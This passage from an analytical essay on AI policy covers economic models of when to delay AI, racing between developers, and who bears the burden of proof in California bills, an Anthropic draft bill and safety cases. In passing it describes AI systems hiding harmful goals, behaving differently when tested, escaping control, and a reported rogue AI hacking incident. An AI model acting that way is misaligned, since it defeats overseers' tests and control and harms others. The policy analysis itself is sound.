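The example favors waiting by assuming that the wait always reveals whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose instead that it exposes only some dangerous technologies, and people go ahead whenever they see no sign of danger. At a 10% risk, waiting is then worth 9 units minus 10 times the share of dangerous technologies that people miss. If they miss a fifth, waiting is worth 7, which is less than the 8 from going ahead now. Waiting is better only if it exposes more than 90% of them. Even if testers catch every dangerous technology, going ahead now is better if false alarms lead them to reject more than one in nine safe ones.

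If waiting brings no information, it has no option value. The gamble in the second period is worth 9 − 10 = −1, so people who waited would give up the technology and end with zero.

The 90% requirement is so high because waiting uses up half the time in which the technology could be useful. If the same tests took a tenth of a period, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.9 units instead of 9, and the tests would only have to expose more than 9% of dangers. A short delay can therefore be right even with poor tests, but a long one requires very good tests or safety work that reduces the danger itself.

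### What people can learn only by using a technology

In the example, the information arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Under dependent learning, people find out only by going ahead, which strengthens the case for at least some use. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the Californian coast, but biologists can study a forest's plants for medicinal uses without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the more realistic assumption for environmental harm. They also pointed out that when learning is dependent, a small amount of development may be enough.

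Suppose people can learn whether the technology is dangerous only by using it, but they could find out with a first-period trial at a tenth of full scale. The trial yields 1 unit if the technology is safe and destroys 10 if it isn't. If the trial goes well, they use the technology fully in the second period. This plan is worth 0.9 − 1 + 9 = 8.9 units, which is better than going ahead fully from the start and almost as good as learning the truth without a trial.

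This depends on a small trial doing little harm. If the trial of a dangerous technology destroys all 100 units, the plan is worth −0.1, and people would do better to go ahead fully or to give up. A faulty medical chatbot used in one hospital harms only that hospital's patients, but a superintelligence that escapes from a small trial could cause the same catastrophe as one in worldwide use.

### Why two economic models disagree about speed

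Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume independent learning. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may have harmful uses. If it does, a disaster reveals them at a random date, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capability. As an example of harm that is hard to reverse, they suggest that schools may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that pupils learn less.

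As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. If they start with a 10% probability that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would cause a disaster after ten years on average, then ten years without one lower the probability to about 4%. The best policy is to allow the technology in the least risky sectors first and expand its use as confidence grows. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption should start slowly and speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely.

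They also find that when the damage from a disaster is large, a technology that promises faster growth should usually spread more slowly. One reason is that the possible damage grows along with the benefits. The other is that with very fast growth, most of the value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of it. This is a problem for critics who treat larger benefits as a reason to hurry. But the second reason assumes a household that lives forever and can enjoy the gains whenever they come, whereas in Bostrom's timing model people die while they wait.

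Companies in the model adopt too fast if they bear only part of the harm. They may also start in the wrong sectors. For example, disinformation made with AI could be terrible for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A government could correct both problems with a separate tax for each sector. If it can't set taxes that precisely, it can still help by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely enough.

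Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that people would learn of the harm even if nobody used AI. In his two-period model, a regulator chooses how widely people use AI in the first period, and wider use makes it more likely that any harm shows up. The next table gives the best first-period level of use when AI yields 10 units a period and a harmful AI does 30 units of damage a period, with the second period discounted by 10%. (The January 2024 version of the paper has sign errors in some of its formulas, so these figures come directly from the model's payoffs.)

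| Chance that AI is harmful | If people can stop using it | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full use | Full use |
| 30% | Full use | About 59% of full use |
| 40% | Full use | None |
| 50% | None | None |

If people had nothing to learn from using AI, the regulator would reject it at any risk above 33%, because the expected damage would exceed the benefit. If they can learn and then stop using it, she accepts a risk of up to about 49%, because what they learn is worth the risk of one bad period. She is much more cautious when they can't stop.

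The two models suit different harms. Gans mainly has in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he compares with the harms of earlier information technology. People are likely to notice these only once AI is in wide use, and they will still be there to respond. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be left to learn from the first period. Acemoglu and Lensman's result doesn't easily apply to that risk either. In their model, years without harm build confidence because the technology is either dangerous or not from the start. AI companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so ten safe years with less capable systems are only weak evidence that a superintelligence would be safe.

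### A cap that changes with the evidence

A regulator rarely knows which kind of learning applies, and AI companies usually know more about their systems than she does. Koh and Sanguanmoo include both kinds of learning in their 2026 paper on speed limits. In their model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The company learns as the technology grows and as time passes, and scale and time can interact. For example, a side effect might appear only when a system is both large and several years old. The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because it keeps an outsized share of the gains or because others suffer most of the harm.

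The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly how much risk it is willing to take. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the rule that does best in the worst case is a cap on how far the technology may advance by each date. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. She raises it faster or slower as she learns more, and leaves the company alone as long as it stays below the cap.

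The company will sometimes go slower than the limit when it has learned something worrying or expects to learn more. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, its choice to slow down leaves society at least as well off. So the regulator never does worse than if she had controlled the technology herself, and she does better whenever the company's private knowledge leads it to slow down.

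Taxes don't give the same protection as a hard limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, describe a company that becomes slightly more optimistic after each stage without a disaster, always just enough to continue, even though society would have stopped given the same evidence. With only a tax on development, this can go on until the expected harm is enormous, whereas a hard limit stops it.

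The 2026 paper also shows that, of all the rules with this worst-case guarantee, the moving cap is the only one a regulator will always want to keep enforcing. This matters because a company may gamble that she will change her mind. The cap remains the best rule if people can also make the technology safer over time, provided that larger systems are no easier to make safe than smaller ones.

These results support a particular form of regulation but don't show how strict it should be. A regulator who thinks that AI is almost certainly safe would set a cap that hardly restricts the company. The model also includes only one company, so no rival can overtake it while it obeys the cap.

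### The AI Futures Project's options

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose aims Lifland described, published more specific proposals for the United States in August 2026. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lists its four options and tests them in an economic model. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.)

| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Pause | Stop improving frontier systems for a time and use all computing power to serve customers |
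| Minimum shares | Reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research |
| Lag | Do AI research only with models that are nine months behind |
| Risk cap | Allow each company at most a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors |

With risk capped at 1% a month, a company that stayed at the cap for a year would create an 11% risk of catastrophe, and three such companies would together create a 30% risk. The cap would do more good if companies reached it only briefly, as they do in Gan's model.

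Gan models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project judges that at full speed this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator wants to keep two promises: a cap of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and a delay of no more than 12 months to any stage of AI development, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up.

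Whether she can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous for the cap, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. In Gan's central case, a company that put all its computing power into safety could halve the risk every 2.9 months and would need about 17 months. With the extra year, 30 months are available. But if research is less than 57% as productive as in the central case, 30 months of nothing but safety research would not be enough, and no plan could keep both promises.

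A plan also has to leave some computing power for building the final system. In the plan Gan studies most closely, the company spends the first year entirely on safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety.

This plan works if research is at least 69% as productive as in the central case. At exactly 69%, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the central case. But customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose everything they would have received in the first two years. Over five years, they lose only 13% of the service's value, because AI services grow so fast in the model that most of their value comes in the later years.

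Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the value customers lose if the promises are kept. If the regulator could rule out anything below the central case, the company could spend only 7.5 months on safety alone and then give customers 39% of its computing power. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the risk would again be about 8%.

The central case rests on another judgment, that strict licensing would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan says the figures show what the AI Futures Project's judgments imply and are not estimates. One assumption that looks especially doubtful is that the company's computing power keeps doubling every six months even while it sells nothing for two and a half years. Investors might well refuse to pay for that growth.

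Someone who thinks 75% is far too high could still favour the plan. If the risk at full speed were 5% and every monthly risk shrank in proportion, the plan would cut it to about 0.3%. By the earlier count of lives, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, and the plan's delay would lower it by about 4.7 points. However, that count assumes people can keep using existing AI while they wait. If every leading company followed the plan, hospitals and drug researchers would also lose access to those companies' models.

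### When slowing down adds risk

A slower pace can also make a catastrophe more likely. Gan separates the danger of building a more capable system, which comes with each advance, from the danger of running existing systems, which builds up every month. Going slower doesn't reduce the number of advances, but it gives each existing system more time to escape control. So a slowdown needs to produce enough safety knowledge to offset the danger added by the extra months.

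If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares that delayed the final system by a year would raise the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. A 21-month lag on the models used for research would raise it by about 17 points, because the lag holds companies back most when their systems are already very capable.

Even if nobody learned anything, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by almost 5 points. The early systems are not very dangerous, and the company would have more computing power after the pause, so it would pass through the most dangerous stages faster. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the risk. The benefit of an early pause disappears if rapid progress is itself more dangerous, as Bostrom feared it would be if chips piled up during a pause.

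If safety research does work, an early pause is far more valuable. In the central case, pausing for a year at the start and moving the computing power for capability research to safety cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Bostrom advises pausing near the end, when safety researchers can study the real system, but Gan finds that the best time to pause would still be the start even if they learned three times as fast by then. If half of what they learned early also became useless for later systems, the best time would move to month 9, but the gain would be small, with a risk of 27% instead of 30%. Whether to pause early or late therefore depends on how fast researchers learn and on whether safety methods carry over from one generation of AI to the next.

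The options also differ in what happens if safety research is less productive than expected. Under a risk cap, the danger stays limited but the delay grows. The company would fall 25 months behind its full-speed schedule if safety research were half as productive as in the central case, and 52 months behind if it were a quarter as productive. Fixed shares of computing power limit the delay instead, at the expense of greater danger. A government would prefer the cap if it mainly fears a catastrophe and fixed shares if it mainly fears losing its lead.

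### When nobody controls the pace

So far, we have assumed that one planner or regulator sets the pace. Several company leaders have said they would rather slow down if their rivals did too, and game theory helps explain why that is hard to arrange.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing their technology until they choose to stop for good. Each earns more when its own technology is better and less when its rival's is. The chance of a disaster that ends both companies' profits depends only on the more advanced technology. Once the risk is high enough, each company wants to stop if the other does.

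If each company can immediately see when the other stops, the race ends. They develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a company would if it always expected its rival to stop at any moment. That may still be too far for everyone else, because the companies count only their own lost profits.

A company that stops racing first falls behind until its rival notices. If that takes too long, both may keep racing until disaster is certain. With faster monitoring they do stop, but each wants the other to stop first, so both go too far, though by less as detection gets quicker.

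Each company may also suspect that its rival would never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both race to disaster. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. In the moderate case, somewhat better monitoring can do harm, because each company is then tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop, but monitoring helps again once it is fast enough.

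Governments could be in a similar position. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause or race to superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe from racing. The outcome depends on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely:

- If the catastrophe seems bad enough, both pause out of self-interest, with no need for an agreement.
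- If it seems somewhat less bad, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so.
- If fear of the rival's victory is stronger, both race. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

This weakens the common claim that rivals will always race, but it doesn't show that they will pause. That depends on how large governments believe the danger is. A state that thinks the risk is 1% would have much less reason to stop than one that thinks it is 15%.

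Rivalry also changes the value of information, which can't harm a person deciding alone. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, however, states race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. They also describe an earlier model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which knowing a rival's progress leads developers to neglect safety. Knowing quickly and reliably that a rival has stopped does seem to help. An agreement could therefore let inspectors confirm that large training runs have ended without revealing how capable each side's systems are.

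### Measurements that would settle the pace

Much of the disagreement about pace is over quantities that researchers could begin to measure now. One is how often safety tests catch a dangerous system. A team could train a set of models, give some of them a hidden harmful goal, and have outside testers try to identify them. The rates of missed dangers and false alarms would show how long a delay the tests could justify. In the two-period example, a test that caught half of all dangers would justify a delay of a tenth of a period but not of a whole one. Some of the models would need to be trained to hide their goals, because a superintelligence might hide its own.

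It would also help to know how many serious problems developers find before they release a system and how many appear only in use. If developers find nearly all of them before release, there is less reason to release systems early to learn from them. If most appear only in use, Gans's case for wider use is stronger, but only for systems whose failures people could contain.

In Gan's model, the productivity of safety research is the most important unknown. Nobody can directly measure how much a month of research lowers the chance of catastrophe. But researchers could take safety methods developed on one AI model, apply them unchanged to its successor, and count how many failures they still prevent. Finding that most of the protection survived over several generations would favour an early pause. If it disappeared each time, early research would achieve little, and the case for waiting until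 the final system existed would be stronger.

A cap on monthly risk also requires measuring the risk itself, which is the hardest measurement to make. Assessors who disagreed as much as the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study would reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Minimum shares of computing power for safety research are easier to check, though inspectors may struggle to tell that research from research that makes AI more capable.

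For competing countries, the important factors are the size of the lead and how long it takes to detect that a rival has stopped or restarted. Before any pause, governments could test detection by having one side shut down a large training run at a secret time and measuring how long the other side's inspectors took to notice.

Some of these measurements could take months, and they would lose much of their value if AI advanced past the systems under study before the results came in. Even someone who doubts that a long delay would help therefore has a reason to support a short one. Gans adds that a government that chooses delay has to make sure the learning takes place. It would need to decide in advance who will run the tests and which results would lead it to end or extend the delay.

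## Deciding who has to prove what

Nobody has yet made most of the measurements that would settle how fast AI should advance, so governments have to decide without them. At this point each side usually says that the burden of proof lies with the other. The phrase runs together four things that a law can settle separately:

- who has to argue first
- who has to produce the evidence
- how strong the evidence has to be, which is the standard of proof
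- what happens if the evidence is inconclusive, which is the default

Drug approval and ordinary product liability have nearly opposite rules about who has to prove what. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and pay for the trials. It needs "substantial evidence" that the drug works and adequate tests of its safety. If the trials are inconclusive, the company can't sell the drug.

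A company can sell a toaster without asking anyone's permission. If the toaster burns someone, that person has to sue and convince a court, with evidence, that the toaster was more likely than not defective and that the defect caused the injury. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company pays nothing and can keep selling the toaster.

A legislature can also change the default and keep most of the other rules. Under a 1938 law, American drug companies already had to apply and supply evidence of safety, but they could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence of safety thin but couldn't show that the drug was harmful. She kept it off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end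 of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 Congress required companies to show that their drugs work and ended the automatic approval, so a drug now stayed off the market if the FDA was unsure about it.

### Why the default matters most when evidence is thin

Suppose tests are conclusive for 90 of every 100 new AI systems. The default determines the outcome for the other 10. If tests are conclusive for only 10, the default determines the outcome for 90, and it hardly matters how carefully the legislature chose the standard of proof.

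Estimates of existential risk are in the second position. In the earlier example, a delay that removed a fifth of the risk was worthwhile if the risk was above 2.5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics' estimates were far below that threshold and the worried group's were far above it. If a government had to show that the risk was above the threshold, it would fail, and so would developers who had to show that it was below, because informed people on the other side would dispute their evidence. The same evidence therefore leads to release if the government has to prove its case, and to delay if the developers have to prove theirs.

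Courts and regulators need a rule for what to do when neither side has proved its case, because they have to justify their decisions to people who reject their best estimate. The planners in the economic models don't need such a rule, because they always have a best estimate and act on it.

### What a concession leaves open

Everyone agrees that cars and aeroplanes can kill people. Yet an American carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal standards and sells them without prior approval, while an aircraft maker needs the government to certify a design before airlines can carry passengers in it. So admitting that a product is dangerous isn't enough to determine who has to prove what.

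In the same way, a critic who accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI can still argue that the government must show that a particular model is dangerous before stopping it. The critic can no longer argue that developers have nothing to answer for. The critic must also give evidence for the benefits, but this duty in a debate is very different from a rule that keeps a product off the market until the evidence arrives.

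### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have put part of the burden of proof on developers. It covered models that took more than $100 million worth of computing to train. Before training one, the developer would have had to write a plan for preventing critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable such harm.

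Opponents described the bill as if it were stricter than drug law. They said developers would have to prove every possible use of a model safe, which researchers at Caltech called "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that the bill then required "reasonable assurance", which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Legislators later replaced this with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases.

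Under the final version of SB 1047, developers would not have needed anyone's approval, but the state's attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court and could have sought penalties only once harm had happened or was imminent. Developers would have had to make their case first, in the safety plan, but if the evidence was inconclusive, the model would have stayed on the market. Mowshowitz concluded in *Guide to SB 1047* that nobody would ever have to "prove" anything, which was right about developers needing approval but not about the attorney general.

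Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes his complaint that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. In the same passage he wrote of "real threats posed by the technology". Newsom accepted that the danger was real but rejected the bill because of which models it covered. The veto left the burden of proof where ordinary liability law had put it.

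A year later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* had presented it in July 2025 as a disclosure law. The largest developers must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic said responsible companies already did much of this voluntarily, and the law stops them from quietly abandoning it when competition increases.

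SB 53 neither bans releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk nor sets a minimum level of safety. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore makes companies disclose evidence and lets officials check it, so that later laws can rest on better information. This is a sensible first step, since a government without evidence can't meet any burden of proof. But collecting evidence doesn't determine how much is enough to justify stopping a model.

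The law also misses some of the evidence that officials would most want. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI that escapes and breaks into another organisation's computers without hurting anyone can fall outside that definition, although the episode might be the best available warning of something worse. In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law had not applied to hacking by OpenAI's AI, which Wiener considered a mistake.

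New York and Illinois have since also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Two proposals that start from a ban

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, instead makes a ban the default. The ban on developing superintelligence would end only if there were "broad scientific consensus" that it could be built safely and kept under control, along with "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed the statement within months, but it has no legal force.

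This is a much harder test than drug approval. The FDA can approve a drug even if some pharmacologists disagree, and it doesn't need public support for each one. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ so much that a broad consensus is a long way off, and a determined minority of scientists might prevent one indefinitely. The statement also doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists. Public support is a form of consent, not evidence of safety. People can reasonably demand it when somebody else is going to risk their lives, but a developer with an excellent safety argument could still fail to get it.

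In November 2025, researchers at MIRI worked out what such a prohibition might look like. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building superintelligence "until catastrophic risks are mitigated", possibly for decades. They sort training runs by the number of arithmetic operations used:

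| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Only developers in the middle row can argue their case. A developer who wants to train a larger model can't get permission by showing that this particular model is harmless, because the coalition would first have to raise the limit. States would also have to convince one another that they were complying, so inspectors would monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

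Scher and colleagues choose such low limits because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. The limits therefore act as a default for when the evidence is inconclusive. They would also apply to a lot of harmless work. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a new model trained with that much computation would be illegal.

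They argue that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction is inconsistent with how people treat other dangers. Nuclear regulators, for example, demand strict precautions against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is strong for anyone who accepts the 10% figure, but it does little to persuade someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% and who would also have to live under the ban. The proposal has not been adopted, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist.

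### The Anthropic draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill. Anthropic's representatives had been quietly pitching it to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The draft would make the largest developers publish safety plans and have outside evaluators assess their models every 180 days.

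The government would have to prove the case for blocking a model, and that would be hard. As Stanciuc (2026) describes it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If the department won, the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

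Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm that could follow from not blocking it.

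Much of the government's evidence would come from evaluators, who would not need a licence. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours, but one who wanted more business would have a reason not to look hard.

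The most important word in the draft is "imminent". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic had proposed letting governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". A model with a 20% chance of escaping human control within three years poses a significant risk, but a court could easily find that the danger isn't imminent. By the time officials could show that a takeover was imminent, they might be unable to stop it.

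*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, to the criticism that the draft "places too high a burden of proof on Commerce". Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He added that the risk thresholds came from California law, though it was probably time to re-evaluate them. But California uses its thresholds mainly to determine what companies must disclose and report, and a threshold that is reasonable for that purpose can be far too high for stopping a disaster.

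Mowshowitz wants officials to block a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards. The default during the argument can then differ from the default after it. For example, a government could be allowed to stop a model for two weeks on reasonable suspicion, but then have to allow its release unless it proved the model was dangerous. By the earlier count of lives, stopping all progress towards superintelligence for two weeks would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points. Blocking one company's model would lose far fewer lives.

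Officials could use such a power, or just the threat of it, to punish a company they dislike. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it. Even if that was the motive, the worry about abuse is reasonable. A short time limit that officials can't extend without a court's approval would address much of that worry.

Congress has not settled any of this. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would set standards for evaluators and make it easier to block a model than Anthropic's draft would. Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but their talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part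 of its draft that overrides state laws. By December 1, Amodei had again asked Congress to adopt his proposals, which had met with a chilly reception outside the company (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who argues first | Who supplies the evidence | Standard | If the evidence is inconclusive | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
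| US drug approval | Maker | Maker | Substantial evidence | No sale | In force |
| Product liability | Injured person | Injured person | More likely than not | Sales continue | In force |
| SB 1047 | Developer, in a safety plan | Developer for the plan, state for a lawsuit | Reasonable care | Release | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Developer, in a published framework | Developer, with checks by the state | None for safety itself | Release | In force |
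| Statement on Superintelligence | Whoever wants to build it | Unspecified | Broad scientific consensus, plus public support | No development | No legal force |
| Proposed international agreement | Whoever wants higher limits | Unspecified for higher limits; states show that they comply | Superintelligence can be built safely | No training above 10²⁴ operations | Proposal only |
| Anthropic draft bill | Government, to block a model | Government, with help from evaluators | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | Release | Draft under revision |

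SB 1047, SB 53 and the Anthropic draft all make developers explain themselves in some form, so the burden doesn't fall entirely on the people raising the alarm. But under all three, a developer can release a model if nobody can settle whether it is dangerous. Only the statement and the proposed agreement reverse that default, and no government has to obey either of them.

### The case for making developers prove safety

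Developers have the models, the training records and the unpublished test results. An official who had to prove that a model was dangerous would need to get most of the evidence from the company that wanted to prove it was safe.

The default also affects how much evidence exists. If a company can release a model unless somebody shows that it's dangerous, looking for dangers only gives its opponents evidence to use against it. A company that must first make a case for safety loses money every week it lacks good tests, so it has a reason to develop them. Compulsory evaluations help when the company lacks that incentive, but they work much better when the developer needs a convincing result.

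Developers also create a risk that falls mostly on other people. Product liability normally corrects this by making a company pay for the damage it does, but that can't work for the largest disasters. If a life is worth $10 million, as in Jones's calculations, an accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage, which no AI company is likely to be able to pay, and after extinction there would be nobody to sue. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, waiting for stronger evidence could also make it impossible to reduce the harm if AI's capabilities leap ahead suddenly.

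These are good reasons to make developers argue first and supply the evidence. But they support a default of no release only for models that might do harm on that scale. Ordinary liability law is enough for a faulty customer-service chatbot.

### The objection that nobody can prove safety

The usual reply is that no one can prove in advance that an AI is safe, so a demand for proof works as a ban. There is a lot of truth in this. Testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a system that fails once in every 1,000 trials on average still has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000.

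Drug companies can run trials like that because each patient is a separate test and a bad reaction harms only one person. Nobody can release a superintelligence 3,000 times to measure how often it takes over. Tests in a controlled setting are safer, but a system that recognises it is being tested may behave differently after its release. A regulator who accepted only test results as evidence of a low risk of takeover would therefore never approve a superintelligence.

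A default of no sale also harms people. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs in America from about 40 a year to 16, with little benefit to patients. He probably blamed the law for too much, since the flow of new drugs also slowed in Britain, though by less. But the problem he described is real. Officials have more reason to avoid approving a bad drug than to avoid delaying a good one, because everyone can see the patients a bad drug harms but nobody can identify those who died because a good one came late.

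Still, the objection is about the standard of proof rather than who should meet it. The FDA doesn't require proof that a drug will never hurt anyone. A critic who thinks certainty is an absurd standard can propose a lower one while agreeing that developers should have to meet it. And if a company says it can't give even a moderately convincing argument that its system won't kill everybody, that is a poor reason to let it go ahead.

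### Safety cases

When engineers can't test for disaster directly, they can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The author states the main claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and supports each with tests or analysis, so a reviewer can see what the conclusion depends on.

Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator must show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and it can't run the platform until the regulator accepts the case. Operators routinely meet this standard, so the requirement doesn't amount to a ban.

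In 2024 the AI researcher Joshua Clymer and three colleagues described four arguments that a safety case for AI could use. A developer could argue that:

- the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried
- safeguards such as monitoring would stop it if it tried
- it wouldn't try, although it could
- AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe

The argument from weakness is the easiest to check, because testers can give a system every advantage and see what it can do, but it stops working as systems get stronger. Testers can also check safeguards by playing a hostile AI, as long as they can think of most of what the AI would. To show that a superintelligence wouldn't try to cause harm, a developer would have to know its goals, and nobody can yet reliably work those out from its network or behaviour. Relying on AI advisers mostly moves the question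 to whether the advisers are safe.

A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the document full of errors, and concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because Nimrods had flown for 30 years. AI developers could likewise assume that a new model is safe because many earlier ones were harmless.

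The possibility of a mistake often matters more than the risk that the case itself estimates. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, but reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 20% should then put it at about

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1%.

That is twenty times lower than before but a hundred times higher than the figure in the safety case. In the running example, a delay that removes all the danger breaks even at a risk of 0.5%, so this person should still want to wait. They should accept a launch only if the chance of a serious flaw is below about 2.5%. Lowering the safety case's estimate from 0.01% to zero would hardly help, so the developer would do better to pay a second team of reviewers to look for flaws in the argument. People who began with very different estimates would at least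 have something specific to examine together.

A safety case is a workable middle standard of proof, because developers must offer more than a promise but don't have to show certainty. Legislators still have to decide what happens by default when reviewers can't agree. A law that only required developers to publish their safety cases would resemble SB 53, while one that required a regulator to accept them first would resemble drug approval. In September 2025, Google DeepMind said it would review a safety case before launching a model that reached certain levels of dangerous capability, which leaves the company to judge its own argument.

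Developers can probably make a reasonable safety case for most present systems by pointing to the systems' weakness and the safeguards around them. For a superintelligence, they would need to show that it wouldn't try to take over, and they don't yet know how. A law that required an accepted safety case would stop them from launching a superintelligence until they could show this. Critics are right that this amounts to a ban for now, but unlike under the proposed international agreement, each developer could end the ban for itself by getting a safety case accepted.

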